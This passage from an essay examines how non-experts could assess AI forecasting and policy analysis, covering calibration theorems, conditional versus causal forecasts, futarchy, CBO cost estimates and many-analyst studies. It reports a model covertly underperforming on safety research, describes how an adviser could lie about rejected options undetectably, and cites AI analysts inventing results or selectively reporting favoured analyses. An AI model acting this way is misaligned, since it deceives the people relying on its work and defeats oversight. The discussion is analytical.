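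Calibration is a stricter test, because events given a 70% chance must happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass this test too, but only by randomising. A fixed rule for forecasting rain can always fail, because it might stay dry whenever the rule gives 50% or more and rain whenever it gives less.

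Pomatto's *Calibration and Approachability* presents a version with only two forecasts, 25% and 75%. The forecaster wants rain on no more than half of the 25% days and on at least half of the 75% days. Suppose the results after 100 days are as follows.

| Forecast | Days | Rainy days | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50 | 30 | 5 too many |
| 75% | 50 | 15 | 10 too few |

The forecaster now picks the next forecast at random, with odds that favour the one with the smaller error. Here the forecaster says 25% with probability 10/15 and 75% with probability 5/15. If it rains, there is a two-thirds chance that the smaller error grows by half a day and a one-third chance that the larger one shrinks by half a day. If it stays dry, there is a two-thirds chance that the smaller error shrinks by half a day and a one-third chance that the larger one grows by half a day. Either way, the sum of the squared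 errors grows by at most a quarter per day on average. After 10,000 days each error will typically be no more than about 50 days, or 0.5% of the total, and that share keeps falling. With more possible forecasts, the forecaster can get as close to perfect calibration as desired. Yet the forecasts depend only on earlier forecasts and earlier weather, so they don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

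Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that ignorant forecasters can pass many tests besides calibration. If a test gives its verdict after a limited time, and someone who knows the true probabilities will pass it at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are, then an ignorant forecaster who knows how the test works can pass it almost 95% of the time, whatever happens. Olszewski and Sandroni extended this result to every test that considers only the forecasts made so far and their outcomes, even if the tester can collect data forever.

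The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. A forecaster who knew which probabilities nature was using would do well by announcing them. The minimax theorem, a standard result in game theory, then implies that some randomized strategy does almost as well whatever nature does.

One way to guard against faking is to require the forecaster to hand over a complete theory at the start, including what it would predict after events that never happen. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test of this kind that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing. Human experts could hardly write down such a theory, but an AI developer could deposit a frozen copy of the system, which would fix much of what it would predict in other circumstances.

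Another approach is to limit what the forecaster can compute. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) presents a fast test that an ignorant forecaster can cheat only by solving extremely hard computational problems. The calibration test lacks this protection, since an ignorant forecaster can pass it with simple arithmetic.

The most practical remedy is to compare rival experts. In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) proved that a simple test can identify, within a fixed time, which of two experts is informed. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart (2008) proposed checking whether each expert stays calibrated when the days are grouped by what the other expert predicted. Suppose that on certain days you say the chance of rain is 50% and your rival says 90%. If it rains on 90% of those days, you were miscalibrated on them, even if you looked calibrated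 overall. The winner of such a comparison may still be ignorant if both forecasters are, so at least one of them should have a record that people already trust.

Forecasting contests also compare rivals, usually by Brier score or a similar measure. Over enough questions, the randomising forecaster would lose to anyone who could tell likely bills from unlikely ones. The theorems are therefore no reason to dismiss the results of an open contest, but they do mean that a developer's calibration chart alone gives the public very little evidence of forecasting skill.

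### Making the record harder to fake

A developer can prove that a forecast existed before the event by publishing a *hash*, a short code that a program computes from a file. The code doesn't reveal the forecast, but anyone who later receives the file can recompute the code and check that it matches. This prevents backdating but not the mailed-predictions swindle, since a developer could publish codes for 1,024 different forecasts under different names and later release only the file that turned out to be right.

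To stop developers from reporting only their successful entries, a registry would have to list every entry in advance and publish all the results, including those of withdrawn entries. Readers could then correct for the number of entries. Medicine has registries like this for clinical trials. But a registry can't detect a developer who enters through several shell companies. It also doesn't count start-ups that never register and would have publicized their results only if they had succeeded.

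If outsiders write the questions and decide the answers, the developer can't choose easy questions or reinterpret vague ones, but laypeople then have to trust the outsiders. Question writers tend to prefer events that will be settled soon and without argument, which leaves out much of what matters in politics. A developer can still gamble on a single election that decides many of the answers.

Putting money at stake discourages careless forecasts, but it protects against selection less than it seems to. A company could open 57,000 accounts with $35 in each and bet on every possible run of results at fair prices. One account would end up with about $2 million, which is also the total the company put in, so the spectacular record would cost it nothing except fees. An exchange could stop this by checking who owns each account, but outsiders could rule it out only if they saw the results of every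 account.

If these measures were used together in a long enough live contest, fraud would be a poor explanation for a clear win. A layperson would only need to trust that the registry was complete and the questions were fair, and would not need to understand the system. People with opposing interests could check the registry and the questions.

### Competence is not sincerity

Suppose an AI system has passed such a test by forecasting a thousand votes honestly and more accurately than anyone else. A government then asks it whether a bill to regulate AI companies would work, and the system's owner would lose billions if the bill passed. The record is evidence that the system can judge well, but a system that would mislead the government on this one question could have produced the same forecasts.

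In Sobel's (1985) model of human advisers, *A Theory of Credibility*, advisers whose motives are uncertain become credible by being reliable, and can eventually benefit from using that credibility to deceive. A good record may even be what makes the deception worthwhile, since nobody would act on the advice without it. *Good Lies* adds that when an adviser reports truthfully to build a reputation, recipients learn about the adviser's ability but not its bias. Advisers with no stake in the decision may also shade the truth. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) found that experts who want to seem well informed typically don't report everything they know. Proper scoring rules remove the incentive to shade the truth only for advisers who care more about their expected score than about how they look.

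AI systems can also perform selectively without instruction from their owners. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. Testers can make this harder by mixing test questions with real ones, so the system can't tell which answers will be checked. That works for routine forecasts, but a system asked about a bill that would regulate its own maker could easily guess that the question was real.

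## Predicting what a policy would cause

Suppose a minimum wage bill passes, and two years later unemployment among workers without a high-school diploma is 5%. Carla had forecast 5% if the bill passed and 4% if it failed. Dev had also forecast 5% if it passed, but 8% if it failed. Carla thinks the bill raises unemployment and Dev thinks it reduces unemployment, yet both forecast the actual rate correctly. They disagree only about what would have happened if the bill had failed, so the outcome can't show which of them understood the policy.

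Over many bills, some will fail, and observers can then score the forecasts of what would happen if those bills failed. But bills don't pass or fail at random, so even when the forecasts for passage and failure are both right, the difference between them may not be the bill's effect.

### A correct forecast that gives bad advice

Alexander gives the example of a party that wins an election because the economy is already in trouble. Such cases can be badly misleading. In an invented example with 1,000 equally likely futures, the government starts a trade war in half of them. The trade war makes both a recession and an opposition victory more likely.

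| | Opposition wins | Government wins |
|---|---|---|
| Trade war | 400 futures, 200 with a recession (50%) | 100 futures, 60 with a recession (60%) |
| No trade war | 100 futures, 10 with a recession (10%) | 400 futures, 80 with a recession (20%) |
| Total | 500 futures, 210 with a recession (42%) | 500 futures, 140 with a recession (28%) |

The correct conditional forecasts are a 42% chance of recession if the opposition wins and 28% if the government wins. No forecaster who had to answer before knowing about the trade war could expect a better score. But an opposition victory lowers the risk by ten percentage points, whether or not there is a trade war. A voter who re-elected the government because of these forecasts would be choosing the riskier option.

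Statisticians write the conditional probability as P(recession | opposition wins) and the causal one as P(recession | do(opposition wins)), where "do" means that someone brings about the victory without changing anything that came before it. Here the conditional probability is 42% and the causal one is 30%, the average of 50% and 10%.

One remedy is to forecast each row of the table separately and compare within rows. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute pointed out to Alexander that an AI system could do this with many background facts at once. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel but manageable for a machine. At least one company already tries something similar, though Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. The list of facts must include every important shared cause, and readers can't tell from the forecaster's scores that one is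 missing. In the example, a system that left out trade wars could still use past elections to forecast 42% and 28%, and it would score well.

### Choosing policies by betting

In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a form of government based on conditional forecasts. Voters would elect representatives to define a measure of national welfare, which could start with GDP and add measures of health, leisure and inequality. Speculators would then bet on how each proposed policy would affect national welfare. If market prices clearly implied that a proposal would raise expected welfare, it would become law.

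The bets are conditional, so traders get their money back if the condition isn't met. Hanson's slides *Conditional Markets* use the example of moving troops. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the United States moves troops costs 30 cents, and one that pays $1 if it moves them *and* a war follows costs 6 cents. The implied chance of war if the troops move is 6/30, or 20%. If the matching contracts for leaving the troops at home cost 70 cents and 7 cents, the implied chance is 10%, and moving the troops seems to double the risk.

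But a government may move troops because secret reports warn of an attack. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight argues that this problem undermines the whole proposal. Dynomight thinks conditional prices deserve the same caution as statistics such as the finding that people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. People with high levels are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D makes little difference. An earlier post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, made a similar objection and gave an example in which a society governed by such markets makes the wrong decision.

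The problem can remain even if the market makes the decision, so that no minister's secrets affect the choice. Dynomight illustrates this with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (a 59% chance) or always lands tails (a 41% chance). Traders buy contracts that pay $1 for heads, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price at the close, and bets on the other coin are called off. Coin A is the better choice, but if the truth about coin B might come out before the close, B's contract is a bargain at 60 cents. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it and the buyer will collect $1. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the buyer will get a refund. Bolton Bailey later ran this as a real market, in which the truth about coin B came out a day before the close. Until then, traders priced B far above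 A.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts the result but not the conclusion. The distortion occurs only if new information arrives after traders set a price and before somebody decides. In Bailey's market, the prices were right by the close. Hanson therefore proposes making the decision immediately after the prices are set and letting officials with inside information trade. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the market could offer "wait" as a third option at each possible moment.

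Hanson's reply seems right for a market that makes the decision itself at an announced time, but it doesn't help much with governments as they are. Ministers know things that forecasters don't and act when it suits them, so a published forecast of what will happen "if the government sends troops" will partly reflect what sending troops reveals about the government's information. This is just as true of a superhuman AI forecaster. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also suggests a more robust remedy, randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that the market has approved. For a clean comparison, bets on what happens without a policy would have to count only when the policy was rejected at random.

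### Why an adviser might lie about the rejected option

The forecasters discussed so far have been honest. A forecaster whose answers determine the policy can have a reason to be dishonest, even without caring which policy is chosen.

Suppose a government will adopt a pension reform if an adviser forecasts that it would make the pension fund more likely to be solvent in 2035. The adviser privately believes that the chance of solvency is 60% with the reform and 5% without it. The government judges advisers by their Brier scores, where lower is better.

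- If the adviser is honest, the government adopts the reform. The adviser's expected score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.
- If the adviser claims that the reform has only a 3% chance of success, the government keeps the old system. The adviser's expected score is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, because the fund will very probably fail as predicted.

Lying about the reform does not hurt the adviser's record, because no outcome will ever contradict the lie. The adviser steers the country into a disaster it can predict, and its correct predictions give it an excellent record.

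Markets create a similar temptation to mislead. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who will hire whichever of two developers the market considers more likely to finish on time. The market gives A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance, but an expert knows that A's true chance is 70%. The expert can profit from correcting A's price only if the manager hires A, and so has an incentive to push B's price below A's, even though B is the better developer.

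Chen and colleagues prove that every option must have some chance of being chosen for a scoring method to guarantee that forecasters do best by forecasting all the options honestly. If the government is certain to reject an option, a forecaster's score can't depend on what that option would have done, so it can't reward a truthful forecast over a false one. Their solution is to choose partly at random and divide each score by the probability that the chosen option had of being selected.

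To apply this to the pension reform, the government might follow the forecasts 90% of the time and do the opposite 10% of the time, multiplying the adviser's score by 10 when it does the opposite. The probabilities cancel out, so the adviser's expected penalty is the sum of the expected Brier scores for the two options. An honest adviser expects a penalty of 0.24 + 0.0475, or about 0.29. Lying about the reform adds (0.60 − 0.03)², or about 0.32, for a total of about 0.61.

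This honesty requires governments to commit to sometimes adopting the policy they believe is worse, which few would be willing to do. They could make that rarer, but if the chance of doing the opposite is 1%, they must multiply the scores by 100, and Chen and colleagues show that the worst-case cost of paying the experts grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. A 1% lottery would be acceptable for choosing between two designs for a tax form, but it would be monstrous to accept a 1% chance of invading a neighbour for the sake of accurate forecasts.

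The guarantee also assumes that the experts care only about their scores, which may not be true of an AI system's owner. A developer who trained a system to score well on the policies that governments adopted might unintentionally teach it to favour predictable policies.

A government that only wants to know which option is best has a cheaper method. It can pay a single adviser more the better things turn out, which gives the adviser a reason to recommend the best option. But laypeople wouldn't learn much about the adviser's competence from the outcome. If the fund is solvent in 2035, the reason may be good advice or a rising stock market.

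### What AI systems have shown so far

Several companies sell conditional forecasts by AI, but there is little evidence about their quality. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found models markedly worse on conditional questions about a year ago, when the models seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was. The experts he consulted think AI is still behind top superforecasters on these questions and expect it to improve gradually. The institute plans to have a better measurement within a few months.

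A forecast can also mislead the person who asked for it even when the model interpreted the question correctly. *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, a post by FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, describes asking Claude Opus 5 about a law to pause the training of the most advanced AI systems. The model gave a 62% chance of an AI-caused disaster costing over $1 billion if the law passed by the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. It gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing, and reasoned that only some great shock could get it through so quickly. The higher figure reflected that shock rather than a prediction that the pause would cause disasters. A legislator who saw the two numbers without the reasoning might well vote against the pause.

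FutureSearch tries to solve this by telling its system to imagine advising someone in the room who is about to decide, and to forecast each option as a separate hypothetical. The company says this works when one person makes the decision, supplies the background, decides soon and can't easily reverse the choice. Grants to charities often meet these conditions, but legislation rarely does. FutureSearch acknowledges that it hasn't fixed the problem in the example of the pause. It cites as evidence its system's record on ordinary forecasts and reasoning that resembles a good human adviser's, but it reports no test of whether the causal forecasts are correct.

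Policy forecasts also often concern amounts, and models that do well on yes-or-no questions may not do well on these. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had about 30 models forecast quantities that grow fast and may suddenly stop growing, such as epidemics, house prices and hyperinflation. For measles in the United States before the vaccine, the generally more capable models gave better forecasts two weeks ahead but worse ones 20 weeks ahead, because they predicted continued growth. In long-range forecasts about a simulated world, the more capable models were better at yes-or-no questions but worse at giving a range of likely values.

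When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices for the late 1980s, it wrote that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation but still followed the trend, and its central estimate was about seven million times too high. That model is no longer the best, and newer ones may do better. Still, a legislature deciding whether to reform its currency needs to know what happens when a trend breaks. A good record on yes-or-no questions would not have revealed this weakness.

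### Replaying the world in Freeciv

The simulated world comes from Freeciv, a free strategy game in which several civilisations found cities, develop technology and fight. A player can load a saved game, change one thing and play on, which is impossible with a real country.

Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, use the game to score causal forecasts. The steps are as follows.

1. Computer players play the game to turn 60, and a program writes a report on each civilisation's cities, money, technology and history.
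2. A model reads the report and forecasts, for example, whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240.
3. The researchers copy the saved game and change one thing. In the first trials they either made a civilisation a republic or gave it 500 gold.
4. The model forecasts again, knowing about the change.
5. The game continues from the altered copy, and the researchers score the new forecast against what happens there.

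All nine models in the main comparison did better with their second forecast than they would have by keeping their first, with average improvements between 0.013 and 0.062, so they had some idea of what the changes would do. Claude Opus 4.5, tested separately, had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions but 0.360 when it was told that a civilisation had become a republic, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Adding an empty condition hardly affected its score, so the conditional wording alone did not cause the worse score.

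Lee and colleagues call these trials demonstrations, and the models date from about 2025. There is also no useful human comparison yet. Ten people answered a few ordinary questions about the game and did no better than someone who bet evenly on every possible answer. The game therefore can't yet show whether any AI has *superhuman* causal judgement.

Luck is another problem, because Freeciv has random events. If a civilisation thrives as a republic in one replay, the change of government may not be the cause. Lee and colleagues propose replaying the same position many times with different random numbers. With 1,000 replays of each version, luck would rarely shift the measured difference in an event's frequency by more than about four percentage points. A layperson could understand such a test, and anyone with a computer could repeat it.

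It is harder to establish whether success in Freeciv would carry over to real policies. Across 30 models, accuracy on ordinary questions about the game had a correlation of 0.43 with accuracy on real data, so the two skills overlap only partly. Alexander suggests that the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting may be similar in both settings, even though the real world is harder to forecast. That is plausible for errors of logic, such as mistaking a sign of trouble for its cause, but less plausible for knowledge of politics, because the game's civilisations follow fixed rules that leave out events such as a finance minister resigning in protest.

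### Predicting the results of experiments

Randomised trials offer a better check, because they measure the effects of real policies on real people. If a coin toss had decided the election in the earlier example, recessions would have followed 30% of opposition victories and 40% of government victories, and that difference is the true effect. No country would choose its rulers by lot, but governments sometimes allocate benefits that way. In 2008 Oregon's public health insurance programme had too few places for everyone who wanted one, so the state held a lottery, and economists compared the winners with the losers.

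A trial also lets laypeople check a system's causal prediction against a published result. They need this because they can't observe how health insurance, for example, would have affected someone who didn't get it.

Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tried something close to this in 2024 with GPT-4, now a very old model. They used 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, in which researchers showed people different messages and measured how their answers changed. GPT-4 simulated the participants' answers, and the effects it predicted correlated at 0.85 with the measured ones, at least as well as the human forecasters' predictions did. Some of the results could have been in the model's training data, but the correlation was 0.90 for experiments still unpublished when its training ended.

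These results are impressive, but a high correlation shows only that the model predicted which effects would be larger. The correlation would have been the same if the model had predicted every effect to be twice its true size, and a government needs to know the size to weigh a policy's benefits against its cost. Survey answers are also much easier to change than people's behavior over the next five years.

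People find it hard to predict the results of behavioural trials. In a 2021 study, Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested 54 programmes meant to get about 61,000 members of an American gym chain to exercise more. Outside judges failed to predict which programmes would work best. This leaves an AI system plenty of room to do better, and it might need only a few such studies to show that it can. A fair contest would give humans and machines the same descriptions before the results were known. It would also include trials whose results went unpublished, because otherwise contestants could do well by guessing that every programme works.

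### Policies that nobody can randomise

Governments can test a policy in a trial if they can give it to some people and withhold it from others, as with cash payments, tutoring, job training and reminders to pay tax. But a small trial may not show what the policy would do on a large scale. If a training scheme helps 100 people find work, they may have taken jobs that 100 other people would have got, and a national scheme might create no jobs. A minimum wage is even harder to test, because if a government assigned different wages to different towns at random, workers and employers would move between them.

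Researchers can't randomly assign wars, constitutions or monetary regimes. Everyone in a country lives under the same constitution, and few countries would choose theirs at random. Economists instead look for situations that happen to resemble a randomized trial, such as a law that took effect in one region a year before it did in a neighbouring one. *InterveneBench* (2026) collects 744 such studies of real policies, about 30% of them on macroeconomics, to test how well AI models reason about interventions and design studies of this kind. Laypeople can't easily check whether a model has designed a good study, because that requires judging whether the two regions would have developed alike without the law, and specialists often disagree about that.

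If a system had predicted the results of hundreds of trials better than any expert, its predictions about policies that can't be tested in trials would deserve consideration. How much weight they should get depends on how similar those policies are to the ones in the trials. Accurate predictions about job training and cash payments would be decent evidence that the system could predict the effects of a new welfare benefit, but poor evidence that it could predict the effects of an invasion. Predicting how people respond to payments takes little of the knowledge needed to predict how a rival government responds to military force.

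## Auditing policy analysis in public

Legislatures often vote on policies whose effects no trial will measure. They can still ask analysts to publish the data, assumptions and calculations behind an estimate, so that people who want to discredit it can check it for mistakes. Laypeople can benefit from this without following the calculations. If capable opponents have a strong motive to find a serious error and a fair chance of finding it, their failure to do so is some evidence that the estimate is sound. An AI system's estimates could gain trust in the same way, without anyone waiting to see how a policy turned out. Human analysts working for the US Congress have worked roughly this way for fifty years.

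### How the Congressional Budget Office estimates a cost

Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974. According to AllGov's *Congressional Budget Office*, distrust of President Richard Nixon was growing, and the new office meant that Congress no longer had to rely on the president's figures. CBO now has about 270 staff and publishes about a thousand cost estimates a year. Its *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026) explains how the staff make these estimates.

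1. They forecast the economy and project the government's revenue and spending over the next ten years, assuming that current laws generally stay in place. CBO calls this projection the *baseline*.
2. They read the bill as written, ignoring what its sponsors intended or might change later.
3. They estimate how people would respond, using published research, government data and advice from outside experts. If a bill changes the rules for a benefit, for example, more people may claim it.
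4. They add estimates of any changes to the tax code, which come from another congressional body, the Joint Committee on Taxation.
5. They publish the difference between the budget with the bill and the baseline, along with an explanation of how they arrived at it.

If the baseline has the government spending $100 billion on a programme and the bill would raise that to $130 billion, the bill costs $30 billion. CBO gives a single figure, which it aims to place in the middle of the range of likely outcomes.

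Most estimates are *conventional*, which means they allow for changes in behaviour but hold the size of the economy fixed. A *dynamic* estimate also counts changes in the whole economy. A tax cut might encourage people to work more, which would recover some of the lost revenue, but the extra borrowing might raise interest rates and make the government's debt more expensive.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) publishes much of its data, the code for some of its models and regular reviews of its past errors. Outsiders can't rerun everything, though, because CBO releases only a general description of some models and keeps its preliminary estimates for unpublished bills confidential. It also never recommends a policy, on the grounds that doing so involves value judgements it should not make.

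### How accurate the estimates have been

*The Accuracy of CBO's Budget Projections for Fiscal Year 2025* (CBO, 2026) compares the projections CBO made in June 2024, adjusted for laws passed afterwards, with the actual budget.

| | Projected | Actual | Error | Average error in past years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.9 trillion | $5.2 trillion | 6% too low | 6% |
| Spending | $6.9 trillion | $7.0 trillion | 2% too low | 3% |
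| Deficit | $2.0 trillion | $1.8 trillion | 0.7% of GDP too high | 1.1% of GDP |

More than a third of the revenue error came from tariffs. CBO had projected $76 billion in customs duties, but the government collected $195 billion because the new administration raised tariff rates. CBO's rules required it to assume rates would stay the same, so this part of the error reveals little about its judgement.

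These figures mostly test the baseline. They don't show whether CBO was right about what any particular bill would do, since that depends on what the budget would have been without the bill. CBO reviews its cost estimates when it has the data, and this is presumably easier for a new grant programme with its own account than for a tax cut that affects the whole economy.

Politicians who dislike an estimate often attack the record of the office that produced it. In 2025 Steve Scalise, the Republican House majority leader, said that CBO had always been wrong about economic growth (OPB, *Trump tax bill will add $2.4 trillion to the deficit*, 2025). Anyone can check a claim like this, because CBO (2025) publishes comparisons of its economic forecasts since 1976 with those of the administration and private forecasters.

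Open the Books, a group critical of CBO, makes a more careful complaint. The Washington Stand, a conservative outlet, quotes the group as saying that CBO's routine forecasts are generally accurate but its estimates for major policies are wildly incorrect. The group also notes that CBO has overestimated revenue about as often as it has underestimated it. This is evidence against a consistent bias in one direction, but a forty-year average could easily hide a bias that affected only a few important bills.

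### A law that cost $3.4 trillion or saved $366 billion

The tax cuts that Congress passed in 2017 were due to expire at the end of 2025. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's main tax and spending law, made them permanent, added new ones, and cut spending on health care and food assistance. CBO's estimates of its cost became a major part of the political fight over it.

The first dispute was over whether economic growth would make up for the lost revenue, as White House officials argued. CBO's conventional estimate was that the version of the bill the House passed would add $2.4 trillion to deficits over ten years, according to CBO's text as reproduced by Claremont McKenna College. House rules also required a dynamic estimate. CRFB, a think tank that favours lower deficits, reports in *OBBBA Would Cost More on a Dynamic Basis, Says CBO* that growth and other economic effects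 would reduce the deficit by $85 billion before interest. But CBO also expected the bill to raise interest rates, adding $441 billion to the cost of debt already in the baseline (Fortune, 2025). The dynamic estimate was therefore $2.8 trillion, higher than the conventional one.

The second dispute was about the baseline. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tax Law to Add $3.4 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025) reports CBO's estimate that the final law would cut revenue by $4.5 trillion and spending by $1.1 trillion, adding $3.4 trillion to deficits. This estimate was relative to current law, under which the 2017 tax cuts would have expired. Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* reports that CBO also compared the law with a "current policy" baseline, which assumed that the tax cuts would continue. On that basis, the law would reduce deficits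 by $366 billion. The two estimates differ by about $3.8 trillion.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) used two baselines without changing its view of the economy. In a letter about the Senate's version, CBO explained that one baseline followed a 1985 budget law and the other included adjustments made by the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee.

Suppose a family pays $400 a month for a car lease that ends in December. It renews the lease at the same price and cancels television subscriptions that cost $40 a month. The family will spend $40 a month less than it does now, but $360 more than if it let the lease end and kept the subscriptions. Its bank balance will be the same whichever comparison it uses.

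Likewise, CBO's two estimates imply the same future deficits, so nobody could refute either by finding a mistake in the arithmetic or by waiting until 2034. They differ because the current-law figure measures how much more the government will borrow than if Congress had done nothing, while the current-policy figure is closer to measuring how the law changes what people pay now.

There is still a good objection to switching between the two. In 2017 Congress made many of the tax cuts temporary, so their official cost left out the years after they were due to expire. If Congress then counts extending them as free, no estimate ever includes the cost of those later years. A layperson can follow this argument without knowing any economics. The 2025 law also contains temporary provisions. American Action Forum reports a later CBO estimate of $4.1 trillion, including interest, and about $5 trillion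 if Congress makes ten of those provisions permanent.

A superhuman AI analyst would face the same problem. Even if it forecast the deficit perfectly, somebody would have to choose a baseline to compare the deficit with, and a user who saw only the headline number might not realise that anyone had chosen one.

### A number that both sides can use

In 2019 CBO estimated the effects of raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour by 2025. Its middle estimate was that 1.3 million workers would lose their jobs and that 1.3 million people would rise out of poverty. About 17 million workers would get a raise. Opponents could cite the report for the job losses, and supporters could cite it for the raises and the drop in poverty.

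CBO was also very unsure how many jobs would be lost, giving a two-thirds chance that the number would be between roughly zero and 3.7 million. A better analyst might narrow that range, and people who oppose the rise only because they fear losing 3.7 million jobs might then change their minds. But even if everyone accepted the middle estimate, they could still disagree about whether the gains were worth the lost jobs.

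Borjas and Breznau (2026) point out in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* that published estimates of how minimum wages affect employment run from strongly negative to strongly positive. This range is wide partly because researchers disagree. One might hope they would agree if they all had the same data and could see one another's work.

### Seventy-three teams and one dataset

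In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams and asked each team whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. Every team received the same survey data from 31 countries, along with figures on immigration. The organisers promised to list everyone as a co-author whatever their team found, so nobody needed a striking result to get published. Teams submitted their plans before running their analyses, and the organisers checked their code and had them correct mistakes.

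The teams produced 1,253 estimates. A little more than half were too close to zero to be statistically significant, a quarter were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. Of the teams' 89 conclusions (some teams gave one for each measure of immigration), 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 held that the data couldn't test it. More experienced researchers did not agree with one another any more than others did. The organisers recorded 107 common choices the teams made, such as which countries to include, but these choices and the researchers' characteristics explained only 5% of the variation.

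In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (2023), Engzell objects that the teams were really testing several hypotheses. They could choose among different measures of immigration and six survey questions, on subjects from jobs to housing, and immigration might affect attitudes to pensions and housing differently. In *Reply to Engzell* (2023), Breznau and Rinke answer that they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, not find the best possible test. Both points seem fair. Voters and ministers usually ask the vague question, though a more precise one would remove some of the disagreement.

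Openness also helped in a later dispute over the same data. Borjas and Breznau concluded that the researchers' politics had influenced their results, because teams that favoured immigration tended to choose methods that produced more positive estimates. Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl reanalysed the data and reported in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* that a coding error had excluded four teams whose results contradicted this conclusion. With those teams included, the effect was no longer statistically significant. They also tried 84 versions of the analysis. According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, only three gave a significant effect, and Borjas and Breznau had used all three.

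Open data let critics find a specific mistake here, and a layperson can understand why leaving out four teams matters. The critics also object to how Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines, which is much harder for a layperson to judge, even with all the code available.

### When AI systems do the analysis

AI systems can now both write and check policy models. A tax and benefit simulator, for instance, calculates what thousands of sample households would pay and receive under current law and under a proposal. PolicyEngine, a nonprofit, publishes the code of its simulators for the United States and the United Kingdom. People can test such a program by entering their own income and comparing the result with last year's tax bill. If an AI system misread a rule when writing the program, enough of these tests would probably reveal the mistake. They wouldn't reveal errors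 in predicting how many people would work less or move their money abroad, and those errors may affect the final estimate more.

The experiments on AI and data analysis are more informative about such predictions, because they also involve choosing among methods. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) had four models, all now old, carry out about 5,000 analyses of three datasets. It specified exactly what quantity to estimate, so Engzell's objection doesn't apply. The AI analysts still often reached opposite conclusions from the same data. In early trials, some invented their results and others repeated published findings instead of analysing the data. In the main experiment, an AI auditor that could see all the code and calculations rejected a third of the analyses.

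The conclusions also depended on the instructions. Bertran and colleagues told some analysts that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to look for evidence for it. The share who supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the two extremes, depending on the dataset. The instructions also affected the conclusions of analyses that passed the audit.

An AI analyst can search for a particular answer without being told to. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave each AI agent the immigration data and a short paragraph stating a belief for or against immigration, and told it to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 analyses and chose one to report. The pro-immigration agents tended to report that immigration increases support for welfare, and the anti-immigration agents tended to report that immigration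 reduces it. A smaller gap remained even after the researchers scrambled the data so that immigration had no relationship with attitudes to welfare.

Across this and three other questions, an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of 160 reports, and a majority of human experts found none in 31 of the 40 they examined. The AI reviewer passed reports from opposing sides at similar rates, so its approval gave a layperson almost no help in choosing between them.

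The reviewers had seen only a summary of the analysis each agent chose, not the 99 it rejected. This is like the mailed-predictions swindle, with analyses in place of letters. An honest analyst can do this without noticing, and a lobby group could do it deliberately for about $1.68 per agent.

### Whether cheap auditors solve the problem

AI also makes it cheaper to uncover this kind of selection. Miao and colleagues recorded every analysis their agents tried on the immigration question, which cost about $100 in total. After review, 4,392 analyses remained, and 71% of them gave a negative estimate. They use such a collection to calculate an *m-value*, which measures how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have done. If 1.5% of the analyses gave a result at least as negative as the reported one, the m-value is twice that, or 0.03, to allow for equally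 unusual results in the other direction. A low m-value gives readers reason to suspect that the analyst picked an unusual method because of the answer it gave. It doesn't prove that the result is wrong, since most of the other analyses may share a flaw.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) used AI agents to audit ten published studies in business and economics. One agent listed the choices the original researchers could have made, a second rated which were valid, a third ran the resulting analyses and a fourth checked the third's work. In five of the ten studies, the data did not support a claim in the text that the findings were robust in some respect. Each audit took hours and cost tens of dollars. An opposition party, a trade union or a local newspaper could afford to audit every major government estimate at that price.

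An audit can also reduce a confusing disagreement to a simple one. In an earlier experiment, Gao and Xiao had 150 AI agents estimate how fast trading in an investment fund had grown. The estimates varied widely, but 95% of the variation came from whether the agents had counted dollars or shares. Once someone points this out, a layperson can decide which one they wanted to know about. Similarly, the choice of baseline for the 2025 tax law explained a gap of trillions of dollars in terms that most voters could understand.

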